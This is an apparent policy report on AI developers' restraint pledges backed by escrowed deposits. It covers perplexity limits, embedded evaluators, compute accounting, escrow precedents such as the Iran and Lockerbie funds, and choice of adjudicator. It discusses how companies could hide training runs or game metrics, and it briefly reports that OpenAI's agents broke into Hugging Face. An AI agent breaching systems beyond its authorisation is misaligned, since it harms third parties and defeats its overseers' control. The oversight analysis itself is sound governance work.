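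An honest company could also exceed a score limit by accident, since developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. Epoch estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, so a testing error of 2 points would equal about six weeks of progress. The contract could avoid some wrongful forfeitures by excusing a company that exceeded the limit by accident, reported the result and stopped using the model.

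The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule is a ceiling on risk, which is the least suitable rule for a deposit. Independent assessors would estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from each company's work, and the company would have to keep that risk below, for example, 1 percent a month. This would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. But honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the project concedes that nobody could prove an assessor was biased.

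### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposed measure is more precise. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of this number, and a lower score means better predictions.

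OpenAI's log-perplexity scores were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities were about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI said models began to consistently solve long-standing math problems at around 0.76.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, all of which would affect a contract. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists them.

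Developers test and train their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI used a sample of its own code, which outsiders cannot check. A neutral tester could partly solve this problem by running every signer's model on the same unpublished text and adjusting for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, so a limit on it would not directly prevent any particular danger. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that score, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence, so steps that look equally safe could become increasingly dangerous.

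The most serious weakness of perplexity as a measure is that it misses improvements made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly improved recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

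Ivanov tried to measure how large this gap is, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. If the result holds for other models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result will carry over exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods the cap does not cover.

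A company might also make its score worse without making its model less useful. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Training on the test text, an ordinary way to cheat, would instead lower the model's perplexity and make it appear closer to the limit than it was.

Even a perfect measure would only determine when a company must stop. As an example of what would let it resume, Pachocki gives a successor to today's tools for reading a model's reasoning. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters, his proposal, like Altman and Brockman's, doesn't specify who would verify this. Signers could not back the proposal with deposits until someone settled who the verifier would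 be.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Checking most of these terms requires someone inside the company who can look at records and ask questions. Embedded evaluators, who were promised employee-like access by Anthropic and OpenAI in September, seem the natural choice.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The METR team that Anthropic admitted in October has employee-level access but only six members. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent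 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced on 16 November, are narrower. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it examines | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the employees they may talk to |
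| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. But none of them has access to its internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

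Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its assessors' access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. In return, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a similar right to explain the conditions of its work is an essential part of its agreement.

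These terms may suit research into how models behave, but they would not work well for a restraint pledge. A company that broke such a pledge would probably do so with an unreleased model. Transluce could not tell the public about tests on that model, although it would send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A contract would need to give evaluators the right to report to the adjudicator without the company's consent.

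Mowshowitz also points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator testing a model for deception might never ask when the next training run started.

Investigators also need enough time on site. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Looking for a hidden training run that may not exist would be harder than investigating a known incident like this one.

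### Computing records and informants

Compute accounting means checking a company's records of what its chips did against the total work they could have done. A hidden run has to use chips diverted from declared work or chips in an undeclared data centre. If the records of a cluster with 10²⁰ FLOPS left 5 percent of a month unexplained, the gap would equal 36 hours of computing at full speed. That is more than enough to break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, though real training runs are slower than the hardware's maximum speed. Small gaps in the records therefore matter, as does the amount of time an auditor allows for ordinary faults and idle chips.

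Records are useful only if the company cannot rewrite them. The AI Futures Project suggests using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there. It thinks companies would find these hard to defeat without tampering with the hardware. For American companies, though, it expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough.

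It adds that if penalties were harsh, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check how a company uses its computing power. Suppose 50 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 64 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 22 percent. If every report led to a forfeiture and honest signers never lost their deposits, the deposit needed to deter a breach would rise from about 8 to about 23.

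In October, OpenAI fired three employees for, it said, breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them would think harder before reporting a breach.

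Signers could agree to protect anyone who contacted the evaluators or the adjudicator, and to pay informants part of a forfeited deposit. But 10 percent of a $10 billion deposit would be $1 billion, enough to tempt someone to exaggerate. A smaller, fixed reward, or one that required documents, would lead to fewer wrongful forfeitures.

### Verification between states

Chinese and American developers are unlikely to let evaluators from the other country work in their offices. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares the problem with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, estimate how long it would need to make a bomb, and schedule visits accordingly. Computation leaves no physical trace, so an inspector visiting a data centre cannot tell what the chips did last week. No one can reliably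 predict how quickly a country's AI will improve between visits, either.

Their preferred solution is to build the rules into the chips. A secure processor beside each chip would watch the data going in and out, block forbidden work such as joining a training run above an agreed size, and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. An agreed number of the parties would have to approve any change to the rules, and the design would be public so that each side could inspect it. Because the processor would do its checks on the spot, neither country would have to send details of its work to the other.

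Such chips would largely replace the deposit, because a company could not profit from a run its hardware blocked. But they would not control the ordinary chips already in use. The AI Futures Project uses the term "dark compute" for computing power outside an agreement's monitoring, and wants governments to limit it early. It also suggests network taps, devices that record the traffic between chips, for agreements between states. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international registry of chips, so that buyers could not quietly accumulate them, but accept that some of the mechanisms they propose, especially changes to hardware, are not ready for use.

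Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could one day do part of this work in software. A developer could use one to prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about it. In June 2025, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse thought these proofs were still too expensive for all but narrow uses in AI. A pledge that included Chinese companies would have to start with cruder evidence, which would require larger deposits.

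## Who could hold the deposits

Evaluators and computing records may show that a signer broke its pledge, but a deposit deters cheating only if someone else already holds the signer's money. An escrow agent holds the deposit where the signer cannot reach it and pays it out when it receives the instructions described in the contract.

An escrow agent normally waits for a document, such as a letter from all the signers or a ruling by the adjudicator, and pays whomever it names. The agent does not decide whether anyone broke a promise. The contract therefore has to say what happens if no document comes. Returning the deposit on a fixed date lets a cheater recover its money by stalling, but holding it until someone orders its release means one hostile rival can lock up an honest company's money for years.

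At 4 percent interest, a deposit of $10 billion earns $400 million a year. The contract must also specify who gets that money, who pays the agent's fees, and who covers the agent's costs if a party sues it. All three questions came up over a deposit between Iran and the United States, according to *Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (1983), a reprint of early rulings by the two countries' joint court.

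### What a developer could put up

| Asset | Value after a breach | How the agent collects | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or short-term government debt | Unchanged | It already has the asset | Ties up the company's capital |
| Bank letter of credit | Unchanged if the bank is sound | It shows the bank the ruling | Uses up the company's borrowing capacity |
| Surety bond | Unchanged if the surety is sound | It makes a claim, which the surety may dispute | Payment may be slow |
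| The company's own shares | Rises and falls with the company | It already has them but must find a buyer | Gives the recipient a stake in the company |
| Computing capacity | Falls as chips age | The data centre's host cuts off access | The host may get at the company's models |

Cash is the simplest deposit and the most expensive for an honest signer. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay as soon as it receives the documents listed in the letter. It does not investigate whether the documents are accurate, and it recovers the money from the company after paying. A surety usually confirms the breach before it pays, which gives a cheater time.

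Suppose a bank charges 1 percent a year for the letter. A deposit of 10 then costs a signer 0.1 a year instead of the 1 it cost in cash, and each member of a three-firm pledge keeps 0.9 instead of nothing. But a bank would charge a financially weak company more, or ask for cash as security. A letter is also no better than cash at deterring owners who expect their company to fail, because they will not be the ones repaying the bank.

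Depositing shares instead of cash partly solves the problem that the required cash deposit can be too large. If half of cheats escape, a company worth $1.4 trillion that could add 5 percent to its value by cheating would need a cash deposit above $140 billion. Suppose it instead puts new shares amounting to a tenth of the company in escrow. If it cheats, its value rises to $1.47 trillion, and losing the shares would cost its owners $147 billion. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, the expected loss is $73.5 billion, slightly more than the $70 billion gain. A company that keeps its pledge gets the shares back and has tied up no cash.

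A deposit of a tenth of the company is still enough if the company doubles in value and cheating still adds 5 percent to that value. If cheating adds 15 percent, the deposit must rise to just over a quarter of the company, so shares reduce the power-shift problem but don't remove it. Like the coal companies' self-bonds, shares are also worth least when a company is desperate. The contract would have to bar the escrow agent from voting the shares and stop the company from issuing enough new shares to make the deposit nearly worthless.

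Taking away computing capacity sets a racing company back in the same area where it hopes to gain. But chips lose value quickly. If they lose a third of their value each year, a deposit worth 15 at signing is worth 10 after one year and less than 7 after two, while the gain from cheating may be growing.

### Iran's Security Account

Hostile states have used escrow with each other. In January 1981, Iran was holding 52 Americans and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Neither government trusted the other to go first, so Algeria acted as intermediary.

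Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), a Dutch government publication, reproduces the agreement between the United States and Iran. The United States would move Iranian assets into an escrow account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had safely left Iran, the money would go to the uses set out in the agreement. Its release therefore depended on a single event that a neutral government could observe directly. Either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, and if it did so before the hostages had left, the money would return to the United States. On 19 January the United States transferred about $8 billion, and the hostages left the next day.

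A second deposit had to last much longer. Iran agreed to leave part of its returning assets in a Security Account to guarantee payment of any claims that American companies and citizens won against it at the new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. The tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) gives the figures. In August 1981 the US transferred $2.038 billion to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion in the Security Account and sent the rest to Iran. Until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it, Iran had to top up the account promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

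Algeria's central bank was the escrow agent, and N.V. Settlement Bank, managed by the Dutch central bank, held the cash. In notes exchanged with the United States, the Dutch government agreed that Settlement Bank would not invest the money in the US or Iran and that creditors could not seize the money in Dutch or American courts. The bank also received broad immunity from lawsuits, although the parties could still sue it in Amsterdam. The Verdragenbank's *Exchange of Notes between the Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1981), a treaty database entry, shows that the Netherlands signed a separate agreement with Iran. Companies cannot create such protections by contract, so they would need a government willing to grant them.

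Iran topped up the account for years, often from interest the account had earned. On 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to about $253.6 million, and Iran stopped adding money. It argued that the pending private claims came to no more than $62 million before interest, so the account already held about four times what was needed. It also promised to add money if an award ever required it.

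The United States took the matter to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in September 1993. In December 2000, the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its obligation, but it issued no order because it expected Iran to comply. When Iran did not, the tribunal formally requested compliance in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004). It also said that it had no power to enforce its decisions, and refused an American request to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran paid.

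The account still served its purpose. According to the US State Department, as quoted in The Jewish Press, the tribunal resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years, and Americans received more than $2.5 billion. But Iran had little reason to fear losing the money in the account, since that money paid awards it owed anyway, and letting the balance fall cost Iran nothing extra. The case is good evidence that a neutral bank can hold money between enemies for decades, but much weaker evidence that a depositor will keep adding to an account, as developers would have to if the gain from cheating grew.

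The first $1 billion also came from Iranian assets that the United States had already frozen, while developers would be depositing money they could otherwise spend. Iran complained, fairly, that the US posted no deposit, whereas every signer of a restraint pledge would post one.

### The Lockerbie money

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 to make it hand over two suspects. By 2003 Libya was ready to pay $2.7 billion, up to $10 million for each victim, but it wanted the sanctions lifted, and the families wanted to be sure they would be paid.

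The lawyers considered two holders for the money, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, according to OODA Loop (2003), which summarised a Reuters report. They chose the BIS, which central banks own. Libya began the transfer on 20 August, and an American spokesman expected it to take two or three days (Dawn, *Libya begins transferring Lockerbie compensation money*). Once the money was there, Libya could write to the Security Council that it had met the conditions for ending the sanctions, and Britain and the United States would support it. The Council voted 13 to 0 in September to lift the sanctions, with France and the US abstaining (The Irish Times, *UN Security Council lifts sanctions on Libya*).

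The contract released the money in steps as different sanctions ended.

| Condition | Payment per victim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The UN lifts its sanctions | $4 million | The UN did so in September 2003, and Libya paid |
| The US lifts its trade and financial sanctions | $4 million | The US did so in September 2004, and Libya paid |
| The US removes Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million | The account expired first, and the money left it in February 2005 |

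Good Morning America reports that the last payment was withdrawn. In May 2006, fifteen months after the withdrawal, the US announced that it would take Libya off the list, according to *Libya*, a report for Congress (Blanchard 2008). In June, Libya said that the escrow fund no longer existed, though VOA noted that Libya left open the possibility of further payments. About $536 million was at stake for the 268 families in the settlement.

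Libya had kept to the terms, but the condition depended on the US government, which was not a party to the contract. Some families said that American officials had called their deal with Libya a private matter. The families needed the government to act by a deadline that did not matter to it. If an AI contract returned deposits on a fixed date, a ruling that came a month late would likewise be of little use to the signers that complied.

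In August 2008 the United States and Libya agreed on a new fund to settle the remaining lawsuits on both sides. Under its terms, posted on the U.S. Department of Justice website, the fund could pay out only once contributions reached $1.8 billion, a condition similar to the threshold in an assurance contract. Libya had paid $1.5 billion for the American claims by the end of October, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline.

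### A holder that American and Chinese firms could both accept

| Holder | Can the parties sue it? | How could a government get at it? | Would both sides accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bank | Yes | Through its licence or its access to dollars | Perhaps, in a third country |
| Central bank | Often not, unless it agrees | Foreign governments can freeze its assets | Perhaps, in a third country |
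| BIS | Its contract partners can, in some matters | Pressure from its member central banks | Most likely |
| Court registry | Rarely | Through its own country's laws | Perhaps, in a third country |
| Government agency | Depends on its law | Directly, by its own government | No |
| Smart contract | There may be nobody to sue | By freezing the digital money it holds | Unlikely |

A pledge among only American companies could use a large bank in New York. The bank would have commercial ties to the depositors, whose loans and share sales generate large fees, but it would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation if it paid the wrong party.

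The choice of holder changes if a Chinese developer signs. Most large dollar payments pass through American banks, so Washington can block a payment even between two foreign institutions. China restricts money leaving the country, so a Chinese developer would probably need official permission to send billions of dollars abroad. Each side would also doubt any holder in the other's country, given cases like Iran's. The US kept $400 million of Iranian money in a trust fund and returned it only in 2016, with about $1.3 billion in interest.

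A third country holding the deposits can also be pressured. In September 2023 the US let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to a restricted account in Qatar, to be spent on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, according to Katten's *Humanitarian Channel in Qatar to Administer $6 Billion in Funds Transferred*. Weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American news organisations reported that Washington and Doha had agreed to keep Iran from using the money for the time being. A central bank's assets can also be frozen. The UN and the US froze billions of dollars belonging to Libya's central bank during the 2011 war and released the money afterwards, according to Central Banking's *UN and US lift sanctions on Libyan central bank*.

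The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) looks like the best candidate. The Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China are both members, its agreement with Switzerland protects deposits from seizure, and it has held money for private families before. However, it normally serves central banks and international organisations, so the US and Chinese governments would probably have to ask it to hold the deposits. Politics can also affect whom it serves, as when it suspended Russia's central bank from its services in 2022.

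Any holder that acts on documents can also be deceived by forged ones. In 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York false orders to move nearly $1 billion. They got away with $81 million. An escrow agent for AI developers would be safer if it confirmed every instruction in person and waited several days before paying.

### Escrow by software

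A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds digital money and pays it out when set conditions are met. Nobody has to trust a banker to follow the instructions. But Omohundro points out in *Regulating AGI* that the program must specify what to do in every situation, and that errors can cost the participants money. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in one such program, The DAO, to drain more than $50 million. Most users of the Ethereum blockchain then agreed to rewrite its records to return the money, so enough pressure can reverse even an automatic payment.

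A program on a blockchain also cannot detect what happens inside a data centre. Somebody has to tell it that a signer has started a forbidden training run, and that person then has the power the program was meant to remove. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a program, the Airlock, that holds the escrow and also checks a mathematical proof before each action by an AI agent. Both parties can inspect the code and confirm which version is running before they sign.

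In their example, a family puts €300 in escrow for a travel agency's AI agent. When the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained a visa, the agency gets the money without the family's approval. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets it back. Questions that no formula can settle, such as whether a hotel is good enough, go to an "expert" that the parties choose when they sign. This could be a particular AI model with a particular prompt.

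This works because a booking leaves a record. A restraint pledge would require proof that something did not happen anywhere in a company, including on computers the software does not control. The expert is also a problem, because the AI models best able to judge the evidence would probably come from the signers.

China also bans most cryptocurrency business, which makes it awkward to hold a deposit shared with Chinese parties on a blockchain. If the deposit were in digital dollars, the company that issued them could freeze them on a government's order. If it were in a cryptocurrency such as ether, its value could halve before anyone broke the pledge.

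### Could a depositor take the money back?

Patell and Guest sketch a scheme for the US government in which a deposit backs a promise not to threaten rival states with powerful AI. They prefer a deposit to an expense that a country cannot recover whatever it does later. A state that secretly meant to attack would also pay such an expense to buy time, and once the money was spent, it would have no further reason to hold back. Similarly, a developer might give $1 billion to safety research to prove its good intentions. The gift may be sincere, but racing would remain as profitable as before.

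Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to agree to such a scheme today. Besides the refund date and the power-shift problem, which limits what any politically feasible sum can do, they worry that a state with new weapons might seize the deposit. As a partial answer, they suggest that the holder destroy the assets as soon as it sees an attack, which would force the attacker to strike its rival and the holder at the same time.

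A company is very unlikely to seize its deposit by force, because it would face the police and lose far more than the deposit. It could try to steal the money by hacking, and AI developers build some of the most capable hacking tools in the world, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A bank can often trace and reverse a fraudulent payment, which is harder with a smart contract. The likelier danger is that a company that regretted its pledge would persuade its own government that the deposit was helping China, and the government would order any bank within its reach to return the money. This is a reason to use a holder in a third country even when all the signers are American.

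The size of the deposit remains a problem for companies, though a deposit in shares would at least grow with the company. The refund date is also still a problem, and Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to leave AI chips indefinitely in a country that could seize or destroy them, while the depositor keeps using them remotely. This would be strange for a government, but most developers already train their models in data centres that belong to others. A signer could agree that the data centre's owner would cut off part of the signer's computing capacity on the adjudicator's order. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so none of them should be responsible for cutting off the company it has invested in.

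## Who could rule that a pledge has been broken

An escrow agent pays out a deposit when it receives a ruling, so the contract also has to name an adjudicator to decide whether a signer broke its pledge. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticized the company for leaving all three questions unanswered.

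### What a ruling needs

The adjudicator has to see evidence that the accused company keeps secret, such as computing records and unreleased models, and understand it well enough to tell a banned training run from ordinary testing. It must also be independent of every signer, because the accusers are the accused company's rivals.

The ruling needs a deadline too. Suppose a breach puts a company six weeks ahead. A ruling that takes a year can still cost the company its deposit, because the escrow agent still holds the money. But honest signers have to decide much sooner whether to keep pacing. In the running example, when one company in five races, each of the other four loses 3 a year, or 0.25 a month. They would still do better to keep pacing than to return to a general race, as long as they trust that only one company is racing. A long unresolved accusation weakens that trust.

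The standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator must be before it takes the money. An earlier example assumed that one signer in ten cheats, and that the evidence points to half of the cheats and 10 percent of honest signers. Only 5 in 14 accusations, or 36 percent, would then be right. That falls short of the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, which requires that a breach be more likely than not. If the evidence instead pointed to 40 percent of cheats and 2 percent of honest signers, 69 percent of accusations would be right, which meets that standard.

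Signers may want more certainty than that. If they think wrongly taking the deposit of a company that kept its pledge is three times as bad as letting a company that broke its pledge keep its deposit, the adjudicator should rule against a company only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

An appeal can correct a mistake, but it also gives a cheat more time. A contract could allow appeals only for bias, fraud, or a ruling on something outside the contract, and set a short deadline for them.

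### Six candidates

| Candidate | Access to secret evidence | Technical skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator such as METR | Already has some | High | Relies on the companies for access | Days or weeks |
| Auditor registered in California | If the contract grants it | Varies | The audited company usually pays | Weeks |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | If the companies agree | High | Answers to the US government | Uncertain |
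| Commercial arbitrators | Whatever the contract makes signers hand over | Low without expert members | Good, if the signers choose well | Two weeks for a temporary order |
| Committee of AI companies | Rivals would resist sharing it | High | Poor | Weeks |
| Court | Can compel it | Low without expert witnesses | Good in the court's own country | Months or years |

METR knows the most about the companies' models, but it would be an awkward judge. Its staff might have found the evidence themselves, and nobody should be both witness and judge in the same case. A company that lost could also refuse to give METR further access to its models.

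A public register of auditors, as under California's 2026 laws, would help signers find an auditor with no ties to any of them. But registration does not prove that an auditor can recognise a disguised training run.

CAISI, an American government office, does not need the companies' money. But a Chinese signer would be unlikely to accept it as a judge, and an American signer that disliked a ruling could complain to the officials above it.

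Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties choose. Under the 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, the chamber normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within two days of a request, who must issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. That order is temporary. A full arbitration often takes a year or more, but the parties can agree on a faster timetable. Arbitrators have less power than courts to get evidence from people who never signed the contract. The contract can partly make up for this by letting arbitrators infer that any records a signer withholds would have counted against it.

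Courts can move quickly. After Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, Delaware's Court of Chancery set a trial for that October. But three months is longer than many of the leads a signatory might gain by breaking its pledge, and court cases tend to put secrets on the public record.

The best arrangement is probably for evaluators to collect the evidence and a standing panel of arbitrators, some of them engineers, to decide the case. Courts would step in only if somebody refused to obey the ruling.

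### One auditor for every developer

An early proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), gave all of these jobs to one body. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons. If one developer's model failed, every participating developer would pause work on similar models until the danger had been studied and reduced.

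In the version they found most promising, each developer would sign a contract with the same outside organisation, called a mutual auditor. The auditor would test all the developers' models, tell the other developers when a model failed, and decide when work could resume, so one body would judge failures and both start and end the pause. They thought only one existing organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), could do the job.

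Developers would probably hesitate to let one auditor decide when they must pause, since a pause could cost a company billions of dollars. They might accept it only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were fairly objective and their main competitors joined. Using several auditors would spread the power, but it would also make it harder to agree on what counts as dangerous, and a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

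In another version, which resembles a restraint pledge with penalties, developers would sign a contract with one another, monitor one another, and take disputes to an independent arbitrator, perhaps a panel of experts. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign it and pointed out that a company could still pay the penalty and carry on.

Their auditor mainly judges whether a model is dangerous, and they expected its access to models to reveal only to some extent whether a company had secretly broken its word. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds the mutual auditor easier to defend under competition law than a direct agreement between rivals, though one company's failed test could still hold back another.

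### A supervisor who can stop work

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (*Who Can Say No?*, October 2026) want to give outsiders more than access. They compare the evaluators that Anthropic has promised with bank supervisors. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, ultimately freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator who has only a desk in the building has none of these powers.

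The supervisor would be a team inside each developer that could forbid actions on a short, published list. These might include starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

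All the developers would pay into a common fund run by the independent body, so no company would directly pay the people who check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that took millions of dollars from Enron while approving its accounts. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks safety-critical software.

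If five companies each pay a fifth of a common fund and one leaves after losing a case, the adjudicator loses a fifth of its income. The signers could avoid this by paying for the whole term in advance. They should also keep the adjudicator's pay the same whatever it decides.

An evaluator depends on the company for continued access to documents and interviews, as well as for money. The contract could fix that access for the full term and let the panel treat a refusal to provide it as evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that some dependence will remain, partly because many qualified people have worked for the developers or will do so later. They would require a waiting period before a supervisor could work for a developer, and would publish every limit on access.

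The proposal also includes rules for the supervisor. A stop would require a specified kind of evidence and last for a specified time, only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the company would have a fast right of appeal. The body would also review decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had strong powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

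Rosenbacke and colleagues want these binding stops to take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, which would make the scheme an assurance contract. The independent body does not yet exist, and three of the four authors have a commercial interest in the idea because they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing a stop could withdraw, reorganise itself or move the work abroad. They write that the contract would hold willing companies but "will not hold the unwilling", for whom they want a law.

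Evaluators also have to consider government investigations. On 30 September, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission can demand documents from people it does not suspect of anything, so it could obtain an evaluator's notes. It could also use a ruling that a company had broken a public promise to help show that the company had deceived the public. Companies therefore have a reason to show evaluators less, and evaluators have a reason to write less down. A contract can require evaluators to keep full records and to tell the company when a demand arrives, but it cannot protect the notes from a lawful demand.

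### How the credit-derivatives committees work

The market for credit default swaps already has a working adjudicator. In these contracts, which resemble insurance against default, the seller pays the buyer if a named company or government suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy. Until 2009 the buyer normally had to notify the seller and point to public evidence of the event. A single seller that disputed the event could hold up a whole chain of trades.

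An independent review written for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the market's trade body, describes the system that replaced those notices (*Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees*, 2024). Five regional committees decide whether a credit event has occurred, and their decision binds everyone who traded on the standard terms.

The committees' members are firms that trade the contracts. Each committee is meant to have ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five investment firms (ISDA 2016). By April 2024 each had only eight or nine dealers and three investment firms. Members complained about the workload and feared lawsuits and investigations.

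A decision that a credit event has occurred needs 80 percent of the votes, or 12 out of 15. According to ISDA (2012), this threshold guards against control by either the buyers or the sellers of protection. If the vote falls short, three outsiders decide. This had happened four times by April 2024. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes a vote that fell short, over whether government intervention in the Portuguese bank Novo Banco counted as a credit event.

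The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) limits external reviewers to judges, senior barristers, and people with at least ten years' experience in law, finance or academia. The pool excludes anyone who has worked for a committee member in the previous three years. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest by the end of the next business day. If the committee cannot agree unanimously on the three reviewers, its secretary draws the remaining names at random. Each side submits a brief of up to twenty pages within seven business days, and the reviewers must decide within five more business days.

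The committees are usually quick. In the five years before the 2024 review they handled 142 questions, answering about 20 percent within a week and 57 percent within 30 days. Some of the others took months. Most of the people the reviewers interviewed, many of whom sat on the committees, thought the decisions were generally right.

The main criticism is that members judge their own bets. The legal scholar Dan Awrey warned that dealers might "vote their book", meaning vote for whichever result pays them. The rules let the person casting a firm's vote know how much the firm stands to gain. A member with a conflict cannot abstain unless the question concerns the member itself or its affiliate, and nobody outside the firm checks whether it follows its own conflict policy. One regulator pointed out that the banks behind LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, manipulated it despite having conflict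 policies.

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees publish how each firm voted, as their *Determinations Committee Decision* shows. This lets outsiders check the votes for self-interest, but it makes members reluctant to vote with the minority, because others have accused dissenters of acting for profit.

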